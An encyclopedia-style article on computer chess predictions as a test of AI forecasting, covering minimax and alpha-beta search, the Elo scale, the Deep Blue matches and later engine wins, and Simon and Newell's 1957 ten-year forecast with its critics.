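# Computer chess predictions as a test of AI forecasting

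## How chess programs choose moves and how playing strength is measured

Between 1957 and 1997, scientists, chess masters and inventors predicted when a computer would beat the world chess champion. Many also expected that a machine able to do this would be intelligent in general, not just good at chess. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Old forecasts about artificial intelligence are usually hard to check, because people disagree afterwards about whether the prediction came true. Chess forecasts are easier to check because the game stayed essentially the same over those forty years, players have numerical ratings, the important matches took place in public, and the outcome is known.

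In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), then working at Bell Telephone Laboratories, listed four reasons chess attracted computer scientists. The legal moves and the goal are sharply defined. The problem is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. The game's separate squares and moves suit a digital machine. People generally believe that good chess takes thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking.

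### Searching the tree of moves

Chess involves no chance and no hidden information, so every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. A machine could in principle find out which by following every line of play to its end, but there are too many lines to follow. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

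A program therefore looks part of the way ahead and estimates the rest. The lines it examines form a tree, with the current position at the root, a branch for each legal move, further branches for each reply, and so on. Depth is measured in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, credits the word to Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early paper on machine learning.

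The program uses a formula called an evaluation function to score each position where it stops looking ahead. Shannon's sample formula starts with the traditional piece values: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king gets 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. The formula takes off half a point for each doubled, isolated or backward pawn, which are hard to defend, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. It totals these values for each side and subtracts Black's total from White's. Suppose White has an extra knight, one more doubled pawn and five more legal moves than Black, while Black has two extra pawns. The score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +1, about a pawn in White's favour. Shannon called the smaller coefficients rough estimates and offered the whole formula only as an illustration.

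Scores like this are misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, White is a queen ahead for only one ply. Programs therefore try to evaluate only quiet positions, and search captures and similar moves a little further before scoring a position.

Minimax is the rule for carrying the scores back from the ends of the tree to the root. White wants a high score and Black a low one, so the program gives each White move the lowest score that Black can force in reply, and then plays the move with the highest of those lows. Shannon drew a tree with three White moves and three Black replies to each, in which the lows were +1, −7 and −6. With nine scores invented to fit those lows, it looks like this:

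| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +5, +3 | +1 |
| B | −7, +8, +2 | −7 |
| C | +4, −6, +9 | −6 |

White should play A. Move C leads to the best position on the board, at +9, but Black has no reason to allow it.

The program doesn't need all nine scores to work this out. Suppose it has finished evaluating A, which guarantees White +1, and the first reply to B scores −7. Black can then hold White to −7 or less whatever the other two replies are worth, so B is worse than A and the program can skip those replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value of the best move. Alpha is the score White is already guaranteed, and beta is the matching limit for Black. At C, the program can stop after the second reply for the same reason, so it evaluates six positions instead of nine and still chooses A.

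How much it saves depends on the order in which the program looks at the moves. If it took B first, then C, then A, it would have to evaluate all nine positions. For the ideal order, Marsland gives a result that Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved. With W moves in every position and a depth of D ply, the smallest possible number of final positions is

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round D/2 up and down to a whole number. For the small tree above that comes to 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For 30 moves and six ply it comes to 53,999, against 729 million without pruning. Put another way, a program with perfect ordering can look about twice as deep for the same work. Real programs order their moves well enough to get close to this: Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, puts the effective number of branches per ply at about 6 after pruning, down from 30 to 40.

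### Full-width and selective search

Shannon called a program type A if it examines every legal move to a set depth. This is full-width search, often called brute force. Shannon had no alpha-beta pruning, so searching three moves by each side meant examining about a billion positions. Even at one microsecond per position, which Shannon thought very optimistic, the machine would take more than 16 minutes per move and still play weakly.

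The alternative, type B, was closer to what strong players do. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in the case Shannon reproduced, the master looked at 16 lines and 44 positions. A type B program drops moves that look pointless and follows forcing moves, such as checks and captures, until the position settles down. But some excellent moves look terrible at first. A sacrifice, for example, puts a piece where the opponent can take it, so a crude filter rejects the move. Shannon warned about this but still leaned towards type B, because he reasoned that even a little selection helps a lot when possibilities multiply a thousandfold with every pair of moves.

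According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, most programmers favored selective search, which discards some moves early, until the 1970s. Faster machines and better search algorithms then put full-width programs, which consider every move, ahead. By 1986 Marsland called the usual methods of discarding moves early unreliable and advised programmers to avoid them, though a sound method would still be useful. Blitz began as a selective program, but its programmers switched to full-width search when they got a Cray supercomputer. Marsland's *A Short History of Computer Chess* (1990) explains that the time saved by discarding moves had often not been worth the risk.

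Anyone predicting the future of computer chess had to decide whether playing strength comes from full-width search or from selecting which moves to examine. If it comes from full-width search, faster computers play better, and a forecaster can try to estimate a date from the growth in speed. If it comes from selection, the date depends on when somebody works out how masters know what to ignore, which is hard to predict.

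Searching everything to a fixed depth has a weakness called the horizon effect. A program that is bound to lose its queen may find moves that delay the loss beyond the last ply searched, and then score the position as if the queen were safe. Marsland gives a position in which a program searching eight ply could give away four pawns one after another in this way, though a beginner would see that the queen was lost anyway. Early programs could calculate faultlessly on one move and blunder on the next, which made their strength hard to judge by eye.

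### The Elo scale

Playing strength is a matter of degree, and people have made mistakes by forgetting this. In the nineteenth century, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess "automaton" must have a man inside because it sometimes lost, and a real machine would always win. There was a man inside, but Shannon pointed out that the argument was bad because a machine that always wins is much harder to build than one that wins occasionally.

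The standard measure of degree is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, a physics professor in Wisconsin. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, describes the system, which the United States Chess Federation had used since 1960 and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, since 1970. The gap between two players' ratings gives the score to expect when they meet. In its common modern form, the expected score of player A against player B is

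E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where Ra and Rb are the two ratings. A win counts 1 and a draw ½. Take a player with 2200 points against one with 2000. The exponent is (2000 − 2200)/400 = −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over 100 games the stronger player should score about 76 points. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses, so E is not the chance of winning a game.

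Elo derived the expected scores from the normal distribution (the bell curve), and the American federation later changed to the formula above. The difference is small. The table in the rating rules of FIDE (2023) also gives 0.76 for a 200-point gap, and for a 400-point gap it gives 0.92 where the formula gives 0.91. Actual results are a little less lopsided than either because the ratings are themselves uncertain. Regan notes that players with a 200-point advantage score somewhat under 75%.

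After each event, a player gains or loses points in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. Under FIDE's rules, the multiplier is 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. A player rated 2400 has an expected score of 0.24 against an opponent rated 2600, so a win adds 10 × (1 − 0.24) = 7.6 points.

Elo set playing levels 200 points apart, with novices below 1200, strong club players just under 2000 and contenders for the world championship above 2600. Top ratings have risen since then. Regan gives 2200 as the informal threshold for a master, 2500 as the rating requirement for the grandmaster title, and 2851 as Kasparov's peak. The last column below applies the formula to an opponent rated 2800.

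| Level | Approximate rating | Expected score against 2800 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | below 1200 | under 0.0001 |
| Club player | 1400 to 2000 | 0.0003 to 0.01 |
| Master | from 2200 | 0.03 |
| Grandmaster | from 2500 | 0.15 |
| World champion | about 2800 | 0.5 |

The figures at the bottom of the scale are rough, since hardly anyone plays such games. The figure for grandmasters is more useful. A program that has just reached grandmaster strength is still rated 300 points below the champion and should score about one point in every seven games they play.

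A rating measures strength only relative to other players. Elo says the numbers themselves are arbitrary and only the differences between them are meaningful. Programs that have played only each other can't be placed on the human scale until some of them have played enough games against people. Elo wanted at least thirty games before trusting a rating calculated from results, but championship-style matches against computers were much shorter. If every game were decisive, a player rated 100 points below the opponent would still win a six-game match about one time in eight.

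The champion also need not be the highest-rated player. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026 at 2804, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. The defending champion going into that year's championship match was Gukesh Dommaraju, who had slipped down the rankings since winning the title in 2024, according to ChessBase's preview, *The young king faces his toughest challenge* (2026).

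### What a checkable forecast contains

A prediction must specify an event, a date, conditions and a confidence level to be marked right or wrong, so "computers will soon beat the best humans" is too vague to mark.

A forecast has to specify whom the program must beat and what counts as a win. Winning one game against the champion is much easier than winning a match, and beating the champion is different from beating the top-rated player or reaching a certain rating. The playing strength that a rating represents also changes over time. A forecaster who wrote "2600" in 1978 would have meant a contender for the title, but by Regan's account the same rating now indicates a strong grandmaster.

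A forecast should give a final date by which the predicted event must happen. "Within ten years" sets one if the forecaster also says when the ten years begin, but "in the foreseeable future" does not.

Conditions are the circumstances of play, especially the time allowed. Less time hurts people and programs to different degrees, so a win in five-minute games is weak evidence about who would win slower ones. If either player is rated 2400 or above, FIDE requires a game on its main rating list to give each player at least two hours, assuming 60 moves. Forecasters can also disagree about whether to limit the machine's hardware and what happens if the champion refuses to play.

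When people make predictions, the detail they most often leave out is how confident they are. Someone who gives an event a 55% chance and someone who gives it a 95% chance may both say they expect it, but if it doesn't happen, that should count far more against the second forecast. The odds someone offers in a bet can substitute for a stated probability, though people also bet for fun and publicity.

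Here is an invented example with all four parts: "There is a 70% chance that by 31 December 1990 a computer will have won a match of at least six games, at tournament time limits, against the reigning world champion." A resolution rule, ideally set before anyone knows the result, settles doubtful cases, such as whether an exhibition match counts and whether the programmers may adjust the machine between games.

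## What counts as beating the world champion, and when it happened

The date when a computer first beat the world chess champion depends on the rule used to resolve the prediction. Under different rules, it happened in 1994, 1996, 1997 or 2006, or has never happened. A prediction of 2000 was three years too late if a match win counts, but six years too early if the computer must have a higher rating than any human.

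### One game

Under the loosest rule, a single win at any speed counts. In 1994 Garry Kasparov, champion since 1985, lost a game with five minutes per side to the program Fritz 3, according to The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* (2017). Few people use that date. Harding explains in *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?* that short-range blunders decide more games when time is short, and people make far more of them than programs do.

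A 1998 match shows how much the speed of play matters. The program Rebel 10 played Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, at three speeds. Rebel won the five-minute games 3–1 and the fifteen-minute games 1½–½, while Anand won the two tournament-speed games 1½–½. Rebel won the match 5–3 overall, but Anand was the winner if only the tournament-speed games count.

Deep Blue first beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, on 10 February 1996 in Philadelphia, in the opening game of a six-game match. IBM's own account, *Deep Blue*, describes this as the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion at tournament speed. Kasparov went on to win the match 4–2. The table gives both Deep Blue matches, with the machine's points first in the running score.

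| Game | 1996 winner | Score | 1997 winner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deep Blue | 1–0 | Kasparov | 0–1 |
| 2 | Kasparov | 1–1 | Deep Blue | 1–1 |
| 3 | draw | 1½–1½ | draw | 1½–1½ |
| 4 | draw | 2–2 | draw | 2–2 |
| 5 | Kasparov | 2–3 | draw | 2½–2½ |
| 6 | Kasparov | 2–4 | Deep Blue | 3½–2½ |

Kasparov treated his loss in the first game of the 1996 match as a warning and looked for weaknesses in Deep Blue's play. In the second game, a configuration error left the program without its book of prepared opening moves, and Kasparov won in 73 moves. After two draws, he offered a draw at move 23 of game 5. The Deep Blue team declined and lost the game. In game 6 he slowly improved his position until Deep Blue's pieces had almost no useful moves. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), a report by two computer-chess researchers, describes a consensus after the match that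 Kasparov had been getting stronger as it went on and would have pulled further ahead in a longer one.

A score of 2 out of 6 corresponds to a rating about 120 points below the opponent's. If a player that much weaker wins one game in nine and draws four in nine, which averages a third of a point per game, it has about an even chance of winning at least one game out of six. A rule that counts a single win as beating the champion will therefore tend to give a date well before the machine is the champion's equal, and the more games they play, the earlier that date is likely to be.

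### The 1997 match

The rematch took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the designers' technical paper, treats the 1996 and 1997 machines as distinct versions. The 1997 machine had more than twice as many chess chips and a redesigned evaluation function, so adding the scores of the two matches would combine the results of two different players. Most experts still expected Kasparov, whose rating had risen to 2820, to score at least four points out of six.

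Game 1 went as expected. Kasparov gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, reached the kind of position that programs misjudged, and won. In game 2 he chose a closed position, where programs had a reputation for weakness, but Deep Blue gradually restricted his pieces until he resigned. At lunch the next day his team told him that he could have forced a draw by giving check repeatedly. He later said he had never before resigned a drawn position.

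Three draws followed. In game 3 Kasparov played an odd first move to get the machine out of its prepared openings and built a dominating position, but he sacrificed a pawn and never had serious winning chances. He missed at least one win in game 4 while short of time, and analysts later found a win he had overlooked in game 5. In game 6 he played a well-known mistake on his seventh move, Deep Blue sacrificed a knight, and he resigned after 19 moves and less than an hour. Schaeffer and Plaat think he mixed up the order of two moves. Kasparov later said he chose the dubious line deliberately because he expected that a program would not give up a knight without an immediate gain.

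The score was 3½–2½. According to the Computer History Museum's description of a photograph of the 1997 press conference, this was the first time a computer beat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls.

In 1980, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin established a $100,000 prize for the first program to defeat a reigning champion (Peterson, 1997, *Silicon Champions of the Game*). The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* describes the condition only as a computer beating a world champion, which a strict reader could have applied to the single game won in February 1996. But the prize was not awarded that year, and Campbell and colleagues say it was for winning a "regulation match". The Fredkin Prize is therefore the closest thing to a resolution rule that existed before the event, and by that rule the date is 11 May 1997.

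### The disputed conditions

Kasparov complained that he had none of the machine's recent games to study, while IBM's team could go through hundreds of his. This was partly because the machine had played so few public games. The full 1996 machine had played only six games under tournament conditions, all against Kasparov. Before the rematch, a smaller version, Deep Blue Jr., played two short matches against grandmasters. But IBM had brought in several grandmasters to test the machine privately, so it probably had more material than it shared. This imbalance matters a good deal to anyone using the match to measure strength.

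The rules also let the programmers alter the machine between games. IBM said it used these breaks to fix weaknesses that had shown up during play. Kasparov's *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, an essay published in Time magazine two weeks after the match, said he found this hard to believe, since any change to a program normally needs weeks of testing. People adjust between games too, and Kasparov had advisers with him. Still, the winner was a machine together with the team adjusting it, so a forecast that specified a fixed program would have needed another match to settle it.

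The accusation of human help came out of game 2. At move 37, Deep Blue could have gone after material with its queen, but it played a quiet bishop move that shut down Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov said only the best players in the world could find such a move. Yet Deep Blue later missed the drawing trick at the end of the game, and he suggested that people might have been choosing some of the moves.

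Schaeffer and Plaat offer an explanation that doesn't involve help from a grandmaster. Deep Blue normally spent about three minutes on a move but spent about fifteen on this one, because the queen move it had preferred began to look worse as it searched deeper. The search went deep enough to show what Kasparov would get in return for the material, but stopped a few plies short of the repeated checks at the end of the game. IBM denied cheating but refused to give Kasparov the machine's logs when he asked for them, though it later put them on the internet. The refusal looked bad, but nobody has produced evidence that a person intervened, and the search explanation accounts for both the good move and the mistake. By 2016 Kasparov was saying that his respect for the Deep Blue team had grown.

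IBM was also the opponent, sponsor and organiser, so it paid everyone who was supposed to be neutral. Schaeffer and Plaat accept this as a fair objection but note that it had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

Kasparov asked for another match of ten games over twenty days, with an independent organiser and the logs of ten Deep Blue games in advance. IBM's scientists would not commit themselves, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Kasparov Wants Rematch With IBM*. By October, IBM had turned him down and retired Deep Blue from chess. *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997) quotes IBM's spokesperson: "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on."

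Of these complaints, only the one about human help, if true, would change whether a computer won the match. The others affect how much can be inferred from the win about the machine's strength. The lack of a rematch limits that inference most, because the 1997 machine's only tournament games against the champion were the six in that match.

### How much six games can show

Deep Blue scored 3.5 points out of 6, or 0.583 per game. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating gap for a score p:

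gap = 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) = 400 × log₁₀(3.5/2.5) ≈ 58

The best single estimate from the match alone is that Deep Blue was 58 rating points stronger than Kasparov, but this estimate is very loose. Deep Blue's six results were 0, 1, ½, ½, ½ and 1, which have a standard deviation of about 0.38. Dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of about 0.15 for the average score. A range of roughly two standard errors either way runs from 0.28 to 0.88, or from about 160 points weaker than Kasparov to about 350 points stronger. Six games are too few for this approximation to be accurate, but a more careful method would still give a wide range.

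A player equal to Kasparov would have a 39% chance of winning a six-game match against him, assuming that half of all games end in draws, as they did in this match, and each side wins a quarter. Each game then works like two tosses of a fair coin, with half a point for each head, so winning the match takes at least seven heads in twelve tosses. By the same method, with a biased coin, a machine 50 rating points weaker than Kasparov would have about a 21% chance of winning.

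It would have taken about 70 games between Kasparov and Deep Blue to distinguish a true lead of 58 rating points from no lead. Even the ten-game rematch Kasparov wanted would not have settled which player was stronger unless one side had won easily.

The calculation also assumes that each game is independent of the one before, but a player shaken by one game may play worse in the next. Kasparov wrote that game 2 left a scar and spoiled his concentration for the rest of the match. In *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (2003), the statistician Jeff Sonas found that, across many events, computers score progressively better against people as a one-on-one match goes on, but not as a tournament goes on. He attributes this mainly to fatigue. A resolution rule based on winning a match counts the win however it comes about, but someone interested in the quality of the moves would want to correct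 for fatigue.

Leading experts did not think the match had shown that Deep Blue was better than Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat judged that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to use his chances. Levy (1997), a chess master who had followed the programs for decades, placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anand and the former champion Anatoly Karpov. Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, wrote in a foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* (2018) that he was convinced Kasparov had still been much the stronger player. While preparing for a match of his own, Kramnik had gone through the 1997 games with the program Fritz on a laptop, and was surprised that Fritz usually chose slightly better positional moves than Deep Blue had.

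Players made these judgements by eye, and they have a reason to be generous to a colleague. Converting good positions into wins is also part of a player's strength. But the judgements fit the arithmetic, which does not rule out that the machine was well below Kasparov's level.

### From drawn matches to clear defeats

If Deep Blue's win had meant that machines were now clearly better, the next matches should have gone their way. They ended level instead.

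In October 2002 Kramnik played Deep Fritz in Bahrain under conditions that addressed most of Kasparov's complaints. The organisers froze the program beforehand and gave Kramnik a copy to practise against for several months. If a game went past 56 moves, he could adjourn it overnight and analyse the position with his copy. He led 3–1 after four games. Then he blundered a piece in game 5 and lost game 6 after a risky sacrifice, and the match finished 4–4.

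Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in New York in early 2003. He won the first game, lost the third and drew the other four (Newborn 2011, *Beyond Deep Blue*). In the last game he had a decent position but offered a draw because he was afraid of blundering. That November he drew 2–2 with X3D Fritz, losing the second game after a blunder.

From 1997 to 2003, machines scored 3½ out of 6, 4 out of 8, 3 out of 6 and 2 out of 4 in matches against Kasparov and Kramnik. Their total was 12½ points from 24 games, half a point above an even score. This total combines four different machines playing under different conditions, so it is only a rough guide to their general level.

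Just before the X3D Fritz match, Sonas (2003) did a wider count in *Man vs Machine*, covering every non-blitz game he could find between a state-of-the-art program and a human rated 2700 or more, grouped by event. The last seven events had all ended level. Sonas concluded that there was no evidence that computers had overtaken the top grandmasters, and doubted that they inevitably would. The first conclusion was reasonable given the figures, but his doubt about the future held up for only about two years.

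The change began in Bilbao in October 2004, when three programs beat a team of three grandmasters, two of them rated above 2700, by 8½–3½. Fritz 8 scored 3½ out of 4 on a notebook computer.

In 2005 Hydra, a machine with 64 processors and custom chess hardware, played six games against Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, and won 5½–½. By the rating formula, that score implies a lead of more than 400 points. Under the coin-tossing model, an equal player would do at least this well in about one match in 315, compared with two in five for Deep Blue's result. Newborn calls it perhaps the first major match in which an engine completely outclassed a top grandmaster. However, Adams was not the champion, and some critics thought he had prepared less carefully than Kasparov and Kramnik.

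In November 2005 three programs beat three former FIDE champions 8–4, again in Bilbao. Ruslan Ponomariov won a game against Fritz there on 21 November, the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions.

A year later Kramnik, still world champion, played Deep Fritz again, in Bonn. The program ran on a computer with two ordinary Intel processors and examined about 8 million positions per second, while Deep Blue had averaged 126 million during its longer searches in 1997. Kramnik had received a copy of the program in advance, and the rules barred changes to it during the match apart from limited updates to its opening moves. Deep Fritz won 4–2, with two wins and four draws. Kramnik lost one game from an even position by overlooking a threat of checkmate on the next move.

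A 4–2 score is not decisive by itself, since an equal player would do at least that well about 19% of the time. The 2006 result is convincing because programs had already won both team events and the Adams match, and no human has since won a serious match against a top program on level terms. It was also the first win over a champion by a program that ordinary people could buy and run, and the program was fixed before the match. The 1997 match did not meet either of these conditions.

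Kramnik's foreword divides the history into a long period when people were better than computers, a close period of perhaps ten to fifteen years, and a permanent period when computers are better. He thought that by about 2010 people no longer had a chance. In 2009, a program on a mobile phone had won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw.

### When the ratings crossed

A forecaster could avoid the luck of short matches by asking when a machine first had a higher rating than any human. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, dates this to 2006. That year the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rating list, and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts also points out that beating Kasparov in 1997 does not imply that Deep Blue had the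 higher rating.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Rybka earned its rating against other programs, and only a small set of games against people linked the SSDF list to the human scale. Until 2000, the list relied on 337 tournament games against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991, according to Sonas. By 2000 the ratings had drifted too high, so that August the SSDF subtracted 100 points from every program's rating. It based the correction on about 100 games from 1997 to 2000 against people whose average rating was below 2400.

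Shifting the computer ratings by 100 points changes the date when machines overtook the top human rating by years. The top program on the corrected list passed 2750 in about autumn 2002 and 2800 in July 2003. Without the correction, those figures would have been 2850 and 2900, so the machines would have passed Kasparov's 2851 in late 2002 or 2003, when they were only drawing matches with him and Kramnik. With a second correction of the same size, Rybka would have been rated 2802 in 2006 and still been behind.

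Sonas thought in 2003 that the rating list had begun drifting upwards again. A program that searches slightly deeper than an older one finds everything the older one finds and a bit more, so it beats it heavily. The extra depth helps less against people, who never searched that far anyway. Ratings calculated only from games against people were lower. On that measure, the top programs performed at 2444 in 1995–1997, 2647 in 1998–2000 and about 2709 in 2001–2003. Sonas's *Computers vs computers and humans* estimated Brutus, the forerunner of Hydra, at 2730 to 2740, which made it second among all programs at the time.

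The 2006 date is uncertain by a year or two in either direction. Hydra's win over Adams and the Bilbao results give it some independent support, because they suggest that the best machines had overtaken people by 2005. By July 2020 the top program on the SSDF list was rated 3558, nearly 700 points above the highest rating any human has reached, and no plausible calibration error would close that gap.

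### The title, and choosing a date

Under the strictest rule, which requires a win in a match for the title, no computer has ever beaten the world champion. Chabris points out in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov remained champion after losing to Deep Blue because the title was not at stake. Human challengers had to qualify, usually through a series of matches against other leading players, whereas IBM paid for its match. Levy assumed in 1997 that any further match would happen only if the title were at stake. FIDE endorsed the 2003 match between Kasparov and Deep Junior and billed it as a "Man vs. Machine" world championship, but no computer has ever played for the human title.

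"World champion" was ambiguous in 1997 because Kasparov had broken with FIDE in 1993 and FIDE recognised Karpov as its champion. Nearly everyone regarded Kasparov as the real champion, but a forecaster who had specified FIDE's champion would have had to wait for the 2006 match against Kramnik, who had reunited the two titles that October.

If a forecast says only that a computer will beat the world champion, May 1997 is the most sensible date to use. Players normally settle the championship by a match, and the Fredkin Prize committee interpreted it the same way with money at stake. If the forecast is about machines becoming stronger than any person, 2005 or 2006 is a fairer date, and using 1997 would misstate the forecast's error by eight or nine years.

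| Resolution rule | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| One game at any speed | 1994 | Fritz 3 beats Kasparov in a five-minute game |
| One game at tournament speed | 10 February 1996 | Deep Blue wins game 1 in Philadelphia |
| A match at tournament speed | 11 May 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| A one-sided match against a top-ten player | 2005 | Hydra beats Adams 5½–½ |
| A higher rating than any human | 2006, give or take a year or two | Rybka 1.2 reaches 2902, against Kasparov's 2851 |
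| A match against the champion, with a fixed program on an ordinary computer | 5 December 2006 | Deep Fritz beats Kramnik 4–2 |
| No realistic chance for any human | about 2010 | Kramnik's judgement |
| The official world title | never | No computer has played for it |

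## Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast of 1957

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon was a political scientist and economist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology who had turned to computers to study how people think. He prepared the talk with Allen Newell, a colleague who also worked for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. The talk came out early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), with a note calling the content a joint product, so the forecast usually credited to Simon was also Newell's.

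In a passage that the economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", with the proviso "unless the rules bar it from competition". They also predicted that in the same period a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics found beautiful, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

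The forecast is easier to check than most old forecasts because it has a deadline, 14 November 1967. The event is less clear. If "champion" strictly means holding the title, even Deep Blue's win in 1997 wouldn't count. The proviso covers a refusal by the chess authorities to let a machine compete, but Simon and Newell didn't explain how to judge the forecast in that case, and they gave no probability. None of this affected the outcome, since no program in 1967 was close to good enough to qualify.

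### What Simon and Newell had to go on

Simon and Newell justified their forecast by citing recent results and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". The results included a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, one that designed small electric motors, one that played decent checkers and several programmed with "the rudiments of chess".

The result they knew best was their own Logic Theorist, a program they had written with the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw to look for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on the foundations of mathematics. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, describe how it compared its current state with its goal and picked steps that reduced the difference. A rule of thumb like this, called a heuristic, saves a lot of searching but doesn't guarantee an answer. The program proved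 38 of the 52 theorems its programmers gave it.

Simon and Newell thought people solve most problems this way, including chess problems. If a master examines fewer than a hundred positions before moving, a program that could select the right hundred wouldn't need a fast computer. The three men put the idea into a chess program, usually called NSS after their initials. Simon later told the magazine Omni that it had goals, responded to cues on the board and was highly selective (Stewart, 1994, *Herbert A. Simon*). It also used what Simon called satisficing, taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The psychologist Fernand Gobet adds in his obituary of Simon that the program could adjust its expectations as it went along. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, wrote in a 1973 letter in the SAILDART archive that it had never been clear to him whether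 the program used alpha-beta pruning.

NSS can't have given them much evidence in 1957. When they described it in print the following year, they said it still had bugs and they couldn't say much about how it behaved. Other people's programs were very weak. One at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board. Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 used the full board, and according to History of Information it could beat an inexperienced opponent.

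The step from logic to chess was also bigger than it looked. A theorem prover that overlooks one valid proof can still succeed with another, but a chess program that overlooks a good reply may lose the game, because the opponent is looking for that reply. A heuristic that works well enough in logic can therefore be much too unreliable for chess. By 1965 a program by Wang had proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics, so the humanlike method was not the strongest even in logic.

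Simon and Newell didn't estimate how strong existing programs were, how fast they were improving, or how much computing a champion program would need, although Shannon had shown in 1950 how to start that last calculation. Even a rough estimate would have given them reason to doubt the forecast. A program rated 1200, the top of Elo's novice range, would have had to gain about 140 points a year for ten years to reach 2600, where the contenders for the title began.

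The mathematician Richard Bellman was among those who objected straight away. He opened his *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* with mock advice to would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions." In their *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell wrote that he considered their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the complaint that the talk had also said machines now think, learn and create, without defining those words. Simon and Newell answered that they meant the words in the same sense as when people apply them to humans.

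Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later wrote chess programs, objected more directly. In a memoir on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he recalls laughing at the forecast because he saw nothing in the RAND program that resembled even master play and it had never played a tournament game. Berliner wrote this after Simon's death in 2001 and got the year of the speech wrong, so some of his confidence may be hindsight, though anyone could have checked the program's tournament record in 1957.

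### Mac Hack and the deadline

When the ten years ran out, the strongest program with a public record was Mac Hack VI, by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer and good chess player at MIT. Work on it began in mid-November 1966, according to *The Greenblatt Chess Program* (Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker, 1967), so nine of the ten years had already passed.

Mac Hack searched selectively. Greenblatt gave it about fifty heuristics drawn from his own knowledge of chess, and it used such rules to decide which moves were plausible enough to follow up. It could also examine every legal move for the first few ply, which kept it out of simple traps.

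In 1967 Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack became the first program to play people in a tournament. It scored half a point from five games and received a provisional rating of 1239. A magazine report reproduced by Chess for All Ages (2017) says it played a couple of pretty combinations, but that its endgame was very weak and its play extremely erratic. It improved quickly, and the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives it a rating of 1400, about the level of a good high-school player. Greenblatt, quoted by ChessBase, recalled that he believed the official figure was 1523 and that its best results were a win against a player rated 1720 and a draw with one rated 1880.

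The last column of the table applies the Elo formula to an opponent rated 2600.

| Measure of Mac Hack's strength | Rating | Expected score against 2600 |
|---|---|---|
| After its first tournament | 1239 | 0.0004 |
| Computer History Museum's figure | 1400 | 0.001 |
| Official rating, as Greenblatt remembered it | 1523 | 0.002 |
| Best performance in one tournament | 1820 | 0.011 |

Mac Hack would have scored about one point in every 90 games against the weakest contender for the title, even if it had played as well as it did in its best tournament. At its official rating, it would have needed about 500 games to score a point.

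### Dreyfus and the ten-year-old

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, attacked the forecast two years before it was due. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), which RAND itself published, he argued that the field repeatedly had early successes and then stalled, and that its leaders publicized its successes but not its difficulties. Chess was his main example. In October 1960 the NSS program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus wrote that its programmers said nothing about its poor games, and that in 1962 Simon published an article on checkmating combinations that made a computer champion sound close.

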